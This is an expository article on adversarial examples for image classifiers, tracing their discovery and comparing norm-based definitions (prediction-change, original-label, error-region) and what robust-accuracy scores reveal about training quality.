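# Adversarial examples in image classifiers: the norm-based definition and what it says about training quality

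## Image classifiers, training and the discovery of adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. In the best-known cases, a neural network labels a photograph correctly, but a tiny change to the pixel values makes it give an absurd label, even though a person comparing the two pictures can see no difference. Most research on image classifiers uses a definition based on distance, in which an altered image counts as adversarial if it lies within a fixed distance of the original and the classifier labels it differently. Security researchers use this definition to find out how easily an attacker could fool a system. Others use it to judge training, arguing that a network that mislabels an image so close to one it labels correctly cannot have learned the task properly. How fair this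 judgment is depends on what training does to a network and on what "properly" means.

### Images, classifiers and training

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A grey-scale picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 brightness values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts every value between 0 and 1. The picture is then a vector x with 784 entries, or a point in a space of 784 dimensions. Colour pictures need three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. Changing a picture means adding a second vector with the same number of entries, called the perturbation, which moves the point.

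A classifier is a function that takes such a vector, x, and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. Its answer, f(x), is the class with the highest score. Every point in the space gets an answer, including the vast majority that look like static and no camera would produce. The function therefore divides the space into regions, one or more per class, and the decision boundary is the surface where the answer changes from one class to another.

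In a neural network the scores come out of a long chain of simple operations, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters w. Training sets these numbers. It needs a collection of images xᵢ, each with its true label yᵢ, meaning the correct class, which in practice is the class that careful human labellers would choose. It also needs a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the true label a low score. Training then looks for parameters that make the average loss small:

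minimise over w: (1/n) · Σ loss(w, xᵢ, yᵢ)

The loss usually includes an extra term that penalises extreme parameter values. Training uses the gradient, the vector of partial derivatives, which points in the direction of steepest increase. Each step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters and moves them slightly in the opposite direction, which lowers the loss a little. Training repeats this many thousands of times. One can also hold the parameters fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the image, which shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken to raise the loss fastest. Training does not use this second gradient, but most attacks on classifiers do.

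Test accuracy is the share of labelled images held back during training that the trained network classifies correctly. Work on attacks calls it clean accuracy because the images are unaltered. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) states the assumption behind it, that all training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Shuffling a dataset before splitting it more or less ensures this. Under this assumption, test accuracy is a very good estimate, but only of the network's average accuracy on images from that distribution. With 10,000 test images and a true error rate of 1.5 per cent, the standard error is only about 0.12 percentage points.

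Three datasets are common in this literature. MNIST consists of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 consists of very small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, cat, frog and truck. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes the classes as completely mutually exclusive, and neither "automobile" nor "truck" includes pickup trucks. ImageNet is the largest of the three. Its yearly recognition challenge used photographs from Flickr and other search engines. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), people labelled each photograph by hand with one of 1,000 categories. Each photograph gets only one label, even if it shows several things. The image size in the table follows *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016).

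| Dataset | Image size | Numbers per image | Classes | Labelled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 10 | 70,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 60,000 |
| ImageNet challenge | 256 × 256, colour | 196,608 | 1,000 | 1,431,167 (2012) |

### Two discoveries in 2013

Research on deliberately fooling classifiers is older than deep learning. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace it back to 2004, when two groups showed that changing a few well-chosen words could get a spam email past a linear filter (one that adds up a weight for each word) while leaving the message readable. For some years afterwards, researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool. As late as 2013, one team reported that its most aggressive evasion strategy got only 0.025 per cent of malicious files past a nonlinear detector, and admitted it had no rigorous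 explanation for this robustness. Biggio and Roli attribute the result to the attack, which suited linear classifiers but was too simple to fool nonlinear ones.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) presented an attack designed for nonlinear classifiers. The classifier has two classes and gives each sample a single score g(x), negative for "harmless" and positive for "malicious". The attack starts from a malicious sample, moves it step by step against the gradient of g, and pulls it back whenever it strays further than a set distance from the start. The paper illustrated the method on MNIST with a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s. The attack could change the grey levels of a 3 by at most 5,000 in total, over all 784 pixels. The resulting images looked only faintly like a 7, but the classifier reliably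 labelled them as 7s. On the more realistic task of detecting malware in PDF files, adding five to ten keywords was enough to get almost any malicious file past a linear classifier. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, because g was nearly flat over large regions and the search had no slope to follow. Adding a term that drew the samples towards known harmless files got the search moving again.

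According to Biggio and Roli, Christian Szegedy and colleagues made the other discovery while studying what deep networks had learned, without attackers in mind. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter the network's label, and they expected to see visible changes to the background or to the structure of the object. This was reasonable, because if a network recognizes an ostrich in much the way a person does, then getting it to label a picture of a dog "ostrich" should require drawing something at least a bit like an ostrich.

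Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wrote the search as an optimisation problem. Given an image x with m pixel values and a wrong label l, find the perturbation r that solves

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0,1]ᵐ

where ‖r‖₂ is the ordinary Euclidean length of r. The last condition, the "box constraint", keeps every pixel value legal so that the answer is still an image. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so they minimised a weighted sum instead, c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), with a standard gradient-based optimiser called L-BFGS, and tuned the weight c to find a small perturbation that still produced the label l.

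"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) reported adversarial examples for every network studied and every sample tried. One of the networks was AlexNet, whose win in the 2012 ImageNet challenge had made deep learning the leading method in computer vision. Altering randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly made it label each of them "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps, and the altered photographs looked the same as the originals.

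The MNIST experiments are less famous but easier to interpret, because they include random noise as a control. A network with two hidden layers of 200 units made no errors on its training images and 1.54 per cent on the test set. Perturbations with an average size of 0.065 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero, while larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused no errors on those images. Even when the noise was so strong that a person could hardly read the digits, the network still classified 51 per cent of the images correctly. So size alone does not explain the failures. The network was very stable in almost every direction but failed in a few particular ones, which random sampling would almost never find.

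Szegedy and colleagues also found that perturbations made for one network could fool another. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves, trained a network on each, and tested each network on adversarial examples made for the other. Examples made for the first network fooled the second 5.9 per cent of the time, against 2.4 per cent for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the same perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1, the rate rose to 43 per cent, while the rate for noise of that size was 2.7 per cent. If these weak spots came from accidents of a single training run, two networks trained on different images would be unlikely to share so many. There are several competing explanations for why they do.

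### The panda

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced the slow optimisation with a single step along the signs of the input gradient. The example that made the subject famous used GoogLeNet, a strong ImageNet classifier of the time. The network labels a photograph of a panda correctly, but changes its answer to "gibbon" when every input value is moved up or down by 0.007. This corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, which would be 1/255, or about 0.004, on a scale from 0 to 1, but is larger here because GoogLeNet's inputs run over a wider range. An ordinary image file cannot record a smaller difference, and Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that, where classes are well separated, a classifier should give the same answer before and after a change this small.

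"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also reports error rates for whole test sets. A maxout network that makes errors on about 1 per cent of unmodified MNIST test digits misclassified 89.4 per cent of them after a single step of size 0.25. Its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6 per cent. A step of this size is clearly visible, but people can still read the digits without difficulty. On CIFAR-10, a step of 0.1 gave an error rate of 87.15 per cent.

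### Why it came as a surprise

Timing partly explains why adversarial examples drew little interest before about 2013. Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example" while helping to write the 2013 paper, points out that machine learning models had routinely made mistakes even on ordinary test sets, so few people were interested in another way to produce them. Then, in about 2013, networks began to match human scores on several benchmarks, and their mistakes needed explaining. These benchmarks don't compare networks with people especially fairly, since few people know all of ImageNet's more obscure classes, such as the dhole, a wild dog.

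Researchers had also assumed that a network would cope with a copy of a familiar photograph in which no pixel had changed noticeably. This seemed too obvious to test, because networks were coping well with new photographs, which differ from the training photographs in nearly every pixel. Szegedy and colleagues saw an apparent contradiction in a network that generalises well but is confused by images indistinguishable from the regular ones.

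High test accuracy is logically consistent with the existence of adversarial examples close to the test images. Test accuracy is an average over images drawn from a distribution, so images with almost no probability under that distribution have almost no effect on it. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are scattered through the space like the rational numbers among the reals, very rare yet near every point. Goodfellow and colleagues found instead that they occupy broad regions rather than fine pockets. Both accounts are compatible with an excellent test score.

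Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that classifiers with excellent test results "are not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". They compared such a classifier to a Potemkin village, a façade that holds up on naturally occurring data but turns out to be fake at points that do not occur in such data. One of their examples was a logistic regression, which classifies by a weighted sum of pixels and can hardly be said to have a concept of "three". It told 3s from 7s with 1.6 per cent error but failed on 99 per cent of the perturbed digits.

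For deep networks, the experiments show that the function is wrong at certain points, but it takes a good deal of interpretation to conclude that the network has not learned the concept. The same paper also offers another explanation, which is that standard training does not specify that the function should resist adversarial perturbations. The loss covers only the training images. A network that reaches a low loss and then fails 0.007 away has done what the procedure rewarded, so the fault could just as well lie in the objective as in the learning. Which description is right depends on what one hoped training would achieve.

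### What "well trained" can mean

People hope for at least three things, and a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows the differences between them most clearly. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training data, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned only where the shapes were and nothing about what they looked like.

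This network is well trained by the usual standard, which is low error on fresh data of the same kind. Test accuracy measures this, and it would have stayed high if nobody had moved the stars.

A more demanding standard is correct answers on a wider range of inputs. Geirhos and colleagues cite classifiers that recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach. They also cite a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones, because it had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan. Goodfellow gives the example of an apple photographed in a mesh bag, which a state-of-the-art system tagged only as "material". Training quality can be understood as how closely a classifier matches the true labels on the inputs that matter, both in the test set and beyond it. Anyone who plans to use the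 classifier cares about this, but it is difficult to say which inputs matter because no dataset lists them.

Another standard is whether a network relies on the features people use. Geirhos and colleagues call the rule people have in mind the intended solution, which in the toy case is to go by shape. They expect a network that uses the intended features to do well on the wider range too, so the two standards tend to be confused, but they are different. Counting white pixels also separates stars from moons, because the moons are smaller. A network that counts pixels would fail a new test set with shapes of random size, but a network that goes by location would pass it as long as the stars stayed in their corners. Good answers on one wider test therefore don't show which features produced them. The human rule is also not always the goal. Geirhos and colleagues note that in medicine one may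 want a classifier that improves on people.

The adversarial examples of 2013 and 2014 do not fit neatly under any of these standards. The networks had already met the first, low error on ordinary data. The perturbed images lie outside the training distribution, which suggests the second, error on a wider range of inputs. But they are an odd sample of that range, because an algorithm chooses each one to fool a particular network and a camera would be unlikely to produce it. The Potemkin village claim concerns the third standard, which features the network relies on. Geirhos and colleagues treat attacks as a worst-case test on unfamiliar data, and say only that a successful one indicates that "something akin to shortcut learning may be occurring". If many test images have an adversarial example nearby, it is therefore unclear whether that count measures error on ordinary data, error on the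 wider range of inputs, or the features the network relies on.

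## Writing the definition: distance, change of label and the true answer

To count the test images that have an adversarial example nearby, researchers need a distance rule to determine which images are nearby and a label rule to determine which of those are adversarial. They mostly agree on the form of the distance rule, but they use several versions of the label rule, and these give very different counts for some classifiers.

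### Distance

Let x be the original image and x′ the changed one, so that the perturbation is x′ − x. For any number p ≥ 1, the p-norm of a vector v with m entries is

‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + … + |vₘ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Setting p = 1 gives the sum of the absolute changes (the L1 norm), and p = 2 gives the ordinary Euclidean length (L2). As p grows, the largest absolute change counts for more, and in the limit the norm equals that change (L-infinity). Researchers also write L0 for the number of nonzero entries. This is not strictly a norm, because doubling a vector should double its norm but leaves the count unchanged. For the perturbation (0.3, −0.4, 0), L0 is 2, L1 is 0.7, L2 is 0.5 and L-infinity is 0.4, so a maximum of 0.5 allows this change under L2 and L-infinity but not under L0 or L1.

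The largest length allowed is the radius, ε. All inputs within that distance of x form the norm ball:

B(x) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε}

For images, we restrict the ball B(x) to points with legal pixel values. Under the standard definition, x′ is an adversarial example for x if it lies in B(x) and the classifier gives it a different label from x.

### Differs from what?

In the ostrich experiments of 2013 nobody had to ask, because the network's old answer, the true label of the old photograph and the true label of the new one were all the same. In general they can come apart. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the literature by which of them a paper compares with f(x′), the classifier's answer on the changed input. With c(x) for the true label of x, the possibilities are these:

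| Definition | x′ in the ball is adversarial if | What one must know to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | the classifier's answers |
| Original-label | f(x′) ≠ c(x) | those answers and the true label of x |
| Error-region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) | those answers and the true label of every x′ |

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, call the original-label definition "constant in the ball" and the error-region definition "exact in the ball". The names describe what a classifier must do to have no adversarial examples. Under the first definition, it must give the correct label for x throughout the ball, and under the second, it must give every point in the ball its true label, even where that differs from the label of x.

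Papers still differ on this. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses the original-label condition. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes an untargeted adversarial example as one that receives any incorrect label, but its formula compares f(x′) with f(x). *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) requires both that the classifier gets the original right and that its answer then changes.

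This looseness is often harmless. If the classifier is right about x, then f(x) = c(x), and the prediction-change and original-label definitions agree. If the true label stays the same throughout the ball, then c(x′) = c(x), and the original-label and error-region definitions agree. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, point out that both conditions nearly hold for accurate classifiers and small perturbations, so in practice the three definitions are nearly equivalent. We can rely on this for the panda example, but less so when judging how well a network was trained, because it assumes that the network already classifies the original inputs correctly.

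### A definition with three conditions

A textbook definition makes these conditions explicit. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, consider two classes, coded 1 and −1, and let the true label also take the value 0 for inputs that are meaningless or irrelevant to the task. They call x′ an adversarial example to x if

1. the distance between x and x′ is at most the radius,
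2. c(x) · c(x′) > 0, and
3. f(x) = c(x) but f(x′) ≠ c(x′).

The product in the middle condition is positive only when both inputs belong to the same class and neither is meaningless. In the illustration, the classes are "panda" and "wombat". A photograph of a panda has the label 1. An image of pure noise has the label 0, so it cannot be an adversarial example, whatever the classifier answers. Adding a little noise to the photograph produces an image that no camera took, but people still see a panda, so its label is 1. If the classifier answers "wombat" for this image, all three conditions hold.

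The definition needs a true label even for inputs that the data would never contain. Petersen and Zech show why with an example. Suppose all the data lie on a horizontal line in a plane, and the true label depends only on whether a point is left or right of a vertical boundary. The classifier's boundary crosses the line at the same place but slopes so gently that it almost runs along the line. This classifier labels every data point correctly, so no test set drawn from the line could reveal a fault. Yet a small step up or down from most points crosses the classifier's boundary while staying well on the same side of the true one.

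### An example on an interval

The differences are easiest to see when each input is a single number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Let the true label be "low" below 0.5 and "high" from 0.5 upwards, and let the radius be 0.05. In one dimension, every p-norm distance equals the absolute difference, so the choice of norm doesn't matter.

A perfect classifier also has its boundary at 0.5. For the input 0.47, the point 0.51 is within the radius, and the classifier labels it "high". This differs from both its label for 0.47 and the true label of 0.47, so 0.51 is an adversarial example under the prediction-change and original-label definitions. Every input between 0.45 and 0.55, or 10 per cent of all inputs, has an adversarial example in the same way. But "high" is the correct label for 0.51, and the classifier makes no errors anywhere, so it has no adversarial examples under the error-region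 definition.

Now move the classifier's boundary to 0.52. It wrongly answers "low" between 0.5 and 0.52, a clean error of 2 per cent.

- Prediction-change: the answer can change for inputs within 0.05 of the new boundary, from 0.47 to 0.57, which is 10 per cent.
- Original-label: low inputs from 0.47 to 0.5 can reach the answer "high" (3 per cent), and high inputs from 0.5 to 0.57 can reach the answer "low" or already get it (7 per cent). The total is again 10 per cent.
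- Error-region: inputs from 0.45 to 0.57 can reach the stretch where the classifier is wrong, which is 12 per cent.
- Petersen and Zech's conditions: only high inputs that the classifier gets right and that can reach this stretch count, from 0.52 to 0.57, which is 5 per cent.

The same reasoning fills in the rest of the table, which gives the percentage of inputs with an adversarial example.

| Classifier | Clean error | Prediction-change | Original-label | Error-region | Petersen and Zech |
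|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary at 0.50 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Boundary at 0.52 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 5 |
| Boundary at 0.60 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| Always "high" | 50 | 0 | 50 | 55 | 0 |

The prediction-change column is nearly useless for judging training. It depends only on how many inputs lie near the classifier's boundary, wherever that boundary is, so the perfect classifier and the one that is wrong on a tenth of inputs both score 10. The original-label column eventually rises, but it does not separate the perfect classifier from the slightly wrong one.

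The error-region column ranks the classifiers correctly, but even a tiny error can make its figure large. With the boundary at 0.5001, the clean error is 0.01 per cent and the error-region figure is 10.01 per cent, because a region of error in the middle of the data is within reach of about a tenth of the inputs, however thin it is. The larger figure is the relevant one for an attacker, but it seems a harsh description of what the classifier has learned, since the boundary is very nearly correct.

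Gourdeau and colleagues give a more extreme case of a perfect classifier with a bad score. A parity function takes a string of zeros and ones and reports whether the number of ones in certain chosen positions is odd or even. Flipping the digit in any chosen position changes the true answer, so every input is one flip away from an input with a different label. Under the original-label definition, a classifier that is always correct therefore has an adversarial example for every input. For this reason they prefer the error-region definition as a foundation, though they concede that checking it requires the true label at points outside the training set. The original-label definition needs only the labels already in the dataset, which largely explains its popularity.

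### The constant classifier

A more familiar counterpart to the last row of the table is a classifier that answers "cat" to every image. Its prediction never changes, so under the prediction-change definition it has no adversarial examples at any radius or under any norm. On a dataset with ten classes of equal size, such as CIFAR-10, its accuracy is 10 per cent.

Under Petersen and Zech's conditions, a classifier that labels every image "cat" also has no adversarial examples, because it cannot get x right and another image of the same true class wrong. Petersen and Zech mention an even stranger case, a linear classifier that has no adversarial examples because it is wrong on every input. This is not a defect if one also reports clean error. The original-label definition does not need that extra figure for the "cat" classifier, because x is in its own norm ball. The classifier is already wrong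 on unperturbed images from the other nine classes, so 90 per cent of images count.

But the original-label definition can also favour a constant classifier. On the interval, with the radius raised to 0.3, the perfect classifier has an original-label adversarial example for 60 per cent of inputs, while the classifier that always answers "high" still has one for 50 per cent. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) notes that the most accurate classifier need not be the one most often correct throughout the ball, and that a constant classifier can do better on this second measure. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) considers the extreme case in which the ball covers the whole input space. A constant function is then the best classifier under the original-label definition, while the true function is the best under the error-region definition.

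### Fitting the ball to the truth

A definition can keep the prediction-change condition and instead forbid perturbations that really change the class. Shi and Ding (2019), in *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification*, object to the prediction-change definition because it includes a picture of a dog altered until both people and the classifier see a cat. They study a problem where genuine changes are clearly distinct from adversarial ones. Each class consists of Gaussian noise around its own centre, and only the direction between the centres carries information about the class. Their "strong adversarial examples" must meet a separate, tighter limit on movement in that direction.

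The effect is large. If inputs have 100 entries, with noise of standard deviation σ in each, and the centres are 6σ apart, the best classifier is wrong on about 0.1 per cent of inputs. If perturbations of length 3σ are allowed, which is less than a third of the typical length of the noise, Shi and Ding's formula implies that the best linear classifier gets 50 per cent of inputs wrong or can be pushed into getting them wrong. The attack moves a typical input halfway to the other centre, where the two classes are equally likely. Limiting movement in the informative direction to σ reduces the figure for the same classifier to about 2 per cent. However, nobody can write down the informative direction for photographs, and Shi and Ding conclude that general systems of this kind would need human knowledge of the classification problem.

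*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) instead lets the size of the ball vary, requiring a classifier to keep its answer constant around x only as far as the best possible classifier does. On the interval, this means a radius of 0.02 around the input 0.48 and 0.4 around the input 0.9. The rule therefore does not penalize the perfect classifier. But the classifier with its boundary at 0.52 fails on every input from 0.5 upwards, either because it gets the input wrong or because its misplaced boundary cuts into the ball around the input. The rule also depends on the best possible classifier, which is normally unknown, so the paper proposes a substitute that can be estimated from data.

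### Robust accuracy, adversarial risk and distance

Each definition gives a score for a whole classifier. Adversarial risk is the probability that a randomly drawn input has an adversarial example in its ball:

Risk = Pr[ some x′ in B(x) has f(x′) ≠ … ]

where f(x), c(x) or c(x′) fills the gap, depending on the definition. The middle columns of the interval table are adversarial risks.

Robust accuracy, the score that most work on image classifiers reports, uses the original label:

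Robust accuracy = Pr[ f(x′) = c(x) for every x′ in B(x) ]

Robust accuracy is therefore 1 minus the original-label risk. *Concave Certificates* (2026) defines this risk image by image, with a loss of 1 if any point in the ball gets a label other than the original's true label and 0 otherwise. Since the ball around x includes x itself, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. The perfect classifier on the interval has a robust accuracy of only 90 per cent because the measure uses the original label.

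The original-label risk is the sum of the clean error and the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but an attacker could break. With the boundary at 0.52, these are 2 and 8 per cent. Some papers instead report an attack's success rate, often counting only the images that the network classifies correctly without the attack. If a network gets 80 of 100 images right and an attack breaks 40 of those, the success rate is 50 per cent and the measured robust accuracy is 40 per cent. If another network gets only 50 of the same images right and the attack breaks 25, the success rate is still 50 per cent, but the measured robust accuracy is 25 per cent. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) distinguishes robust accuracy, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network, from measured robust accuracy, which counts only the failures that a particular attack finds. Any attack can miss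 some failures, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one.

The third kind of score uses no radius and measures the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Diochnos and colleagues define robustness as the average of this distance over all inputs. Under the prediction-change definition, this is the average distance to the classifier's own decision boundary. On the interval, it is 0.25 whether the boundary is at 0.50 or 0.52. Under the error-region definition, robustness falls from infinity to 0.24 when the boundary moves from 0.50 to 0.52.

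Diochnos and colleagues also compare the definitions on learned rules, where prediction change is misleading. Suppose that each input is a list of 100 features, each present or absent with equal probability, and that the true answer is "yes" only if the first 20 are all present. A classic learning algorithm called Find-S starts by requiring all 100 features and drops a requirement whenever a "yes" example lacks that feature. Only about one input in a million is a "yes" example, so an ordinary training set contains none, and the learned rule keeps its 80 unnecessary requirements. The rule is still wrong on only about one input in a million.

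Distance here is the number of features changed. By Diochnos and colleagues' formula, it takes 50 changes on average to change the learned rule's answer and 10 to change the true rule's, so on this measure the badly learned rule is five times as robust as the true one. Finding an error in the learned rule is much easier. Supplying the missing features among the first 20, about 10 on average, makes the true answer "yes" while the learned rule's answer stays "no".

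### When the original is the mistake

In most cases so far, the classifier has labelled the original correctly and the changed input incorrectly. Mu and Lim raise the opposite case, in which the classifier gets the original wrong and a neighbour right. They ask whether the original should then count as the adversarial point relative to the neighbour.

On the interval with the boundary at 0.52, the classifier wrongly calls the input 0.51 "low" and correctly calls its neighbour 0.53 "high". Under the prediction-change definition, 0.53 is an adversarial example for 0.51, even though the classifier labels it correctly. Under the original-label and error-region definitions, 0.53 is not adversarial, but 0.51 is an adversarial example for itself, with a perturbation of zero. Mu and Lim's own definition, like Petersen and Zech's, requires the original input to be classified correctly, so 0.51 has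 no adversarial example. If the test set contains 0.53 instead, 0.51 is an adversarial example for 0.53.

Mu and Lim keep their definition despite the ambiguity, which does little harm to a total score because robust accuracy records a failure whichever of the two inputs is in the test set. The ambiguity matters more when someone reads individual adversarial examples as evidence of what went wrong in training. If the label changes between two neighbouring images, a decision boundary runs between them, but the change doesn't show which of the two images is misclassified.

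### Targeted and untargeted examples

All these definitions are untargeted, meaning any different label will do. A targeted adversarial example must receive one particular wrong label t, so the condition becomes f(x′) = t. Goodfellow gives the example of an intruder at a door with face recognition, where the system has to mistake the intruder for a specific person who has access, not just for somebody else.

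Targeted and untargeted searches are equivalent when there are two classes, as Shi and Ding note, since there is only one wrong answer. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they could differ considerably. An untargeted search may end with one breed of dog labelled as another, an error that many people would make, while a search with the target "ostrich" shows that the network can be made to give an absurd label. The untargeted version is the natural choice for counting errors, but it counts both kinds of mistake equally.

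Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used images at several resolutions to measure how much larger a perturbation had to be, in L2 distance, to produce a chosen label than to produce any wrong label. The difference was small and shrank as the resolution rose. They add that the comparison depends on whether one averages over all target classes or takes the hardest.

### Mistakes without a norm ball

Goodfellow points out that the field has no agreed definition and prefers one that does not mention distance. Under this definition, an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has designed to cause a model to make a mistake. The apple in the mesh bag qualifies because Goodfellow looked for a setting that would confuse the system. The standard is correct behaviour rather than human perception. People are the best available judges of what a photograph shows, but they fall for optical illusions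 too, and ideally a machine would be harder to fool. The attacker need not succeed, because if only successful attempts counted, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100 per cent by definition.

A network's mistakes matter for judging its training whether or not they lie close to a test image, and Goodfellow's definition covers them all. Its requirement that an attacker intend the mistake suits this purpose less well, since the same photograph of an apple would expose the same weakness if an innocent shopper had taken it. The definition is also hard to apply in practice because it does not specify a set of inputs to search. Two researchers who thought of different inputs would get different error rates for the same network, and somebody would have to label every image they came up with. Comparable error rates require a fixed limit on what the attacker may do, and a norm ball is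 one way to set it.

### Counterfactual explanations

Researchers also use a similar search to explain automated decisions. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to an input that would have changed the outcome. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) discusses an example in which a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because the applicant's income was £30,000, and that it would have agreed at £45,000. Such an explanation is found by searching for the closest x′ for which f(x′) is the desired answer. Szegedy and colleagues searched in the same way for images that their network would misclassify as ostriches.

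Browne and Swift conclude that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent. They argue that only the first explain a decision to people, because income means something to people and the brightness of a pixel does not. Attacks that change a single, visible pixel also explain nothing, so they reject the suggestion that attacks on images fail to explain only because they spread tiny changes over too many pixels.

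Freiesleben (2020) disagrees in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*. For a picture of a 3, there is a nearest picture that a perfect digit classifier labels 9, and that picture is a good counterfactual. But it really is a 9, so the classifier has not been fooled. Freiesleben therefore defines an adversarial example as an input within the radius that the classifier labels differently from the original, and wrongly. A counterfactual's label may be right or wrong, but the counterfactual must be as close to the original as possible, not just within the radius, because a more distant one could include changes that had nothing to do with the decision.

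Much of this dispute depends on the choice of definition. Browne and Swift's formula contains only the classifier's outputs, so it expresses the prediction-change definition. Under that definition the equivalence holds, but even a perfect classifier has adversarial examples. Freiesleben avoids this by adding the error-region condition. This seems better for judging training, since the nearest change of label shows only where a network's decision boundary is, not whether it is in the wrong place. But the condition needs a true label at x′, and Freiesleben accepts that some inputs have none, because they are too unrealistic or because expert judges disagree about them. Such inputs cannot be adversarial examples under this definition, whatever the network outputs.

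## Why the definition is an indirect measure of training quality

Someone who judges training wants to know how often the network gives the true label on the inputs that matter. If R is the collection of those inputs, the wanted quantity is

Quality = Pr[ f(x) = c(x) ], for x drawn from R

Nobody can compute this, because R contains countless images that have no label. Researchers report measured robust accuracy instead. For n test images xᵢ with true labels yᵢ, it is

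Score = (1/n) · (number of xᵢ for which the attack finds no x′ in B(xᵢ) with f(x′) ≠ yᵢ)

The score uses neither R nor the true label of x′. Inferring training quality from the score takes several steps, which the literature mostly discusses one at a time.

### Borrowed labels

People can label more images to test a network outside its test set, but this takes a lot of human work. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which networks had to tell birds from bicycles. Attackers could submit any image, but it counted only if every human judge agreed that it unambiguously showed a bird or a bicycle. A network could decline to answer, but it lost if it made a single confident error. Because people had to look at every submission, the organisers planned to accept at most ten a day from each team. Attack images are also made to fool a particular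 network, so each new network would need another round of labelling.

Goodfellow calls human labelling of attack images slow and expensive, and describes the norm ball as a cheap, automatic replacement. If a test image is labelled "3", the computer assigns that label to every image within the radius and can then mark the network's answers without further human help. The idea goes back to the panda paper, where Goodfellow and colleagues remarked that training on adversarial examples resembles asking a person to label new points, except that the person is replaced by "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points".

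Ideally, one would test a classifier on the entire input space, but nobody can label all of it. Images close enough to a labelled example share its label, so the radius should be as large as possible without changing the class. Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that the radius is small so that people cannot see the change. On MNIST, an L-infinity radius of 0.25 lets each pixel take at least 64 different values, so one digit's label applies to at least about 10¹⁴¹⁶ images. Even so, the images within this radius of any of the 70,000 digits make up less than one part in 10²³³ of all possible images. Most of the rest are irrelevant noise, but some are digits written slightly further to the left.

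### Four substitutions

Assembled in one place, the substitutions behind a robustness score are these:

| What one wants | What the score uses | When this fails |
|---|---|---|
| The true label of the changed image | The label of the original | The change has altered what the image shows |
| All images that still show the class | A norm ball | Images that matter lie outside the ball |
| The worst image in the ball | The worst image an attack finds | The attack misses some failures |
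| Quality on all relevant inputs | A score at one norm and radius | Other norms or radii rank the networks differently |

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) states the assumption behind the usual definition, which is that small changes under the chosen distance do not change the true class. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) proves what follows if this holds. Its theorem assumes that the true label is constant in the ball around every input the data can produce, and that inputs from different classes are at least two radii apart. Then, however an attacker perturbs the inputs within the radius, the network's accuracy is at least the share of original inputs that it classifies correctly and for which a certificate rules out any change of answer in the ball. For each such input x and any perturbed version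 x′ in the ball, the network's answer f and the true label c satisfy f(x′) = f(x) = c(x) = c(x′), where the last equality is the assumption about the true label.

The assumption fails in the interval example at every radius above zero, because "low" and "high" meet at 0.5. With the classifier's boundary at 0.52, an attacker can reduce its accuracy on perturbed inputs to 88 per cent, below the supposed minimum of 90. The perfect classifier also scores 90 per cent, although it is never wrong. A wrong borrowed label can therefore make the score either too high or too low. For photographs, only people looking at the perturbed images can determine whether the labels still apply.

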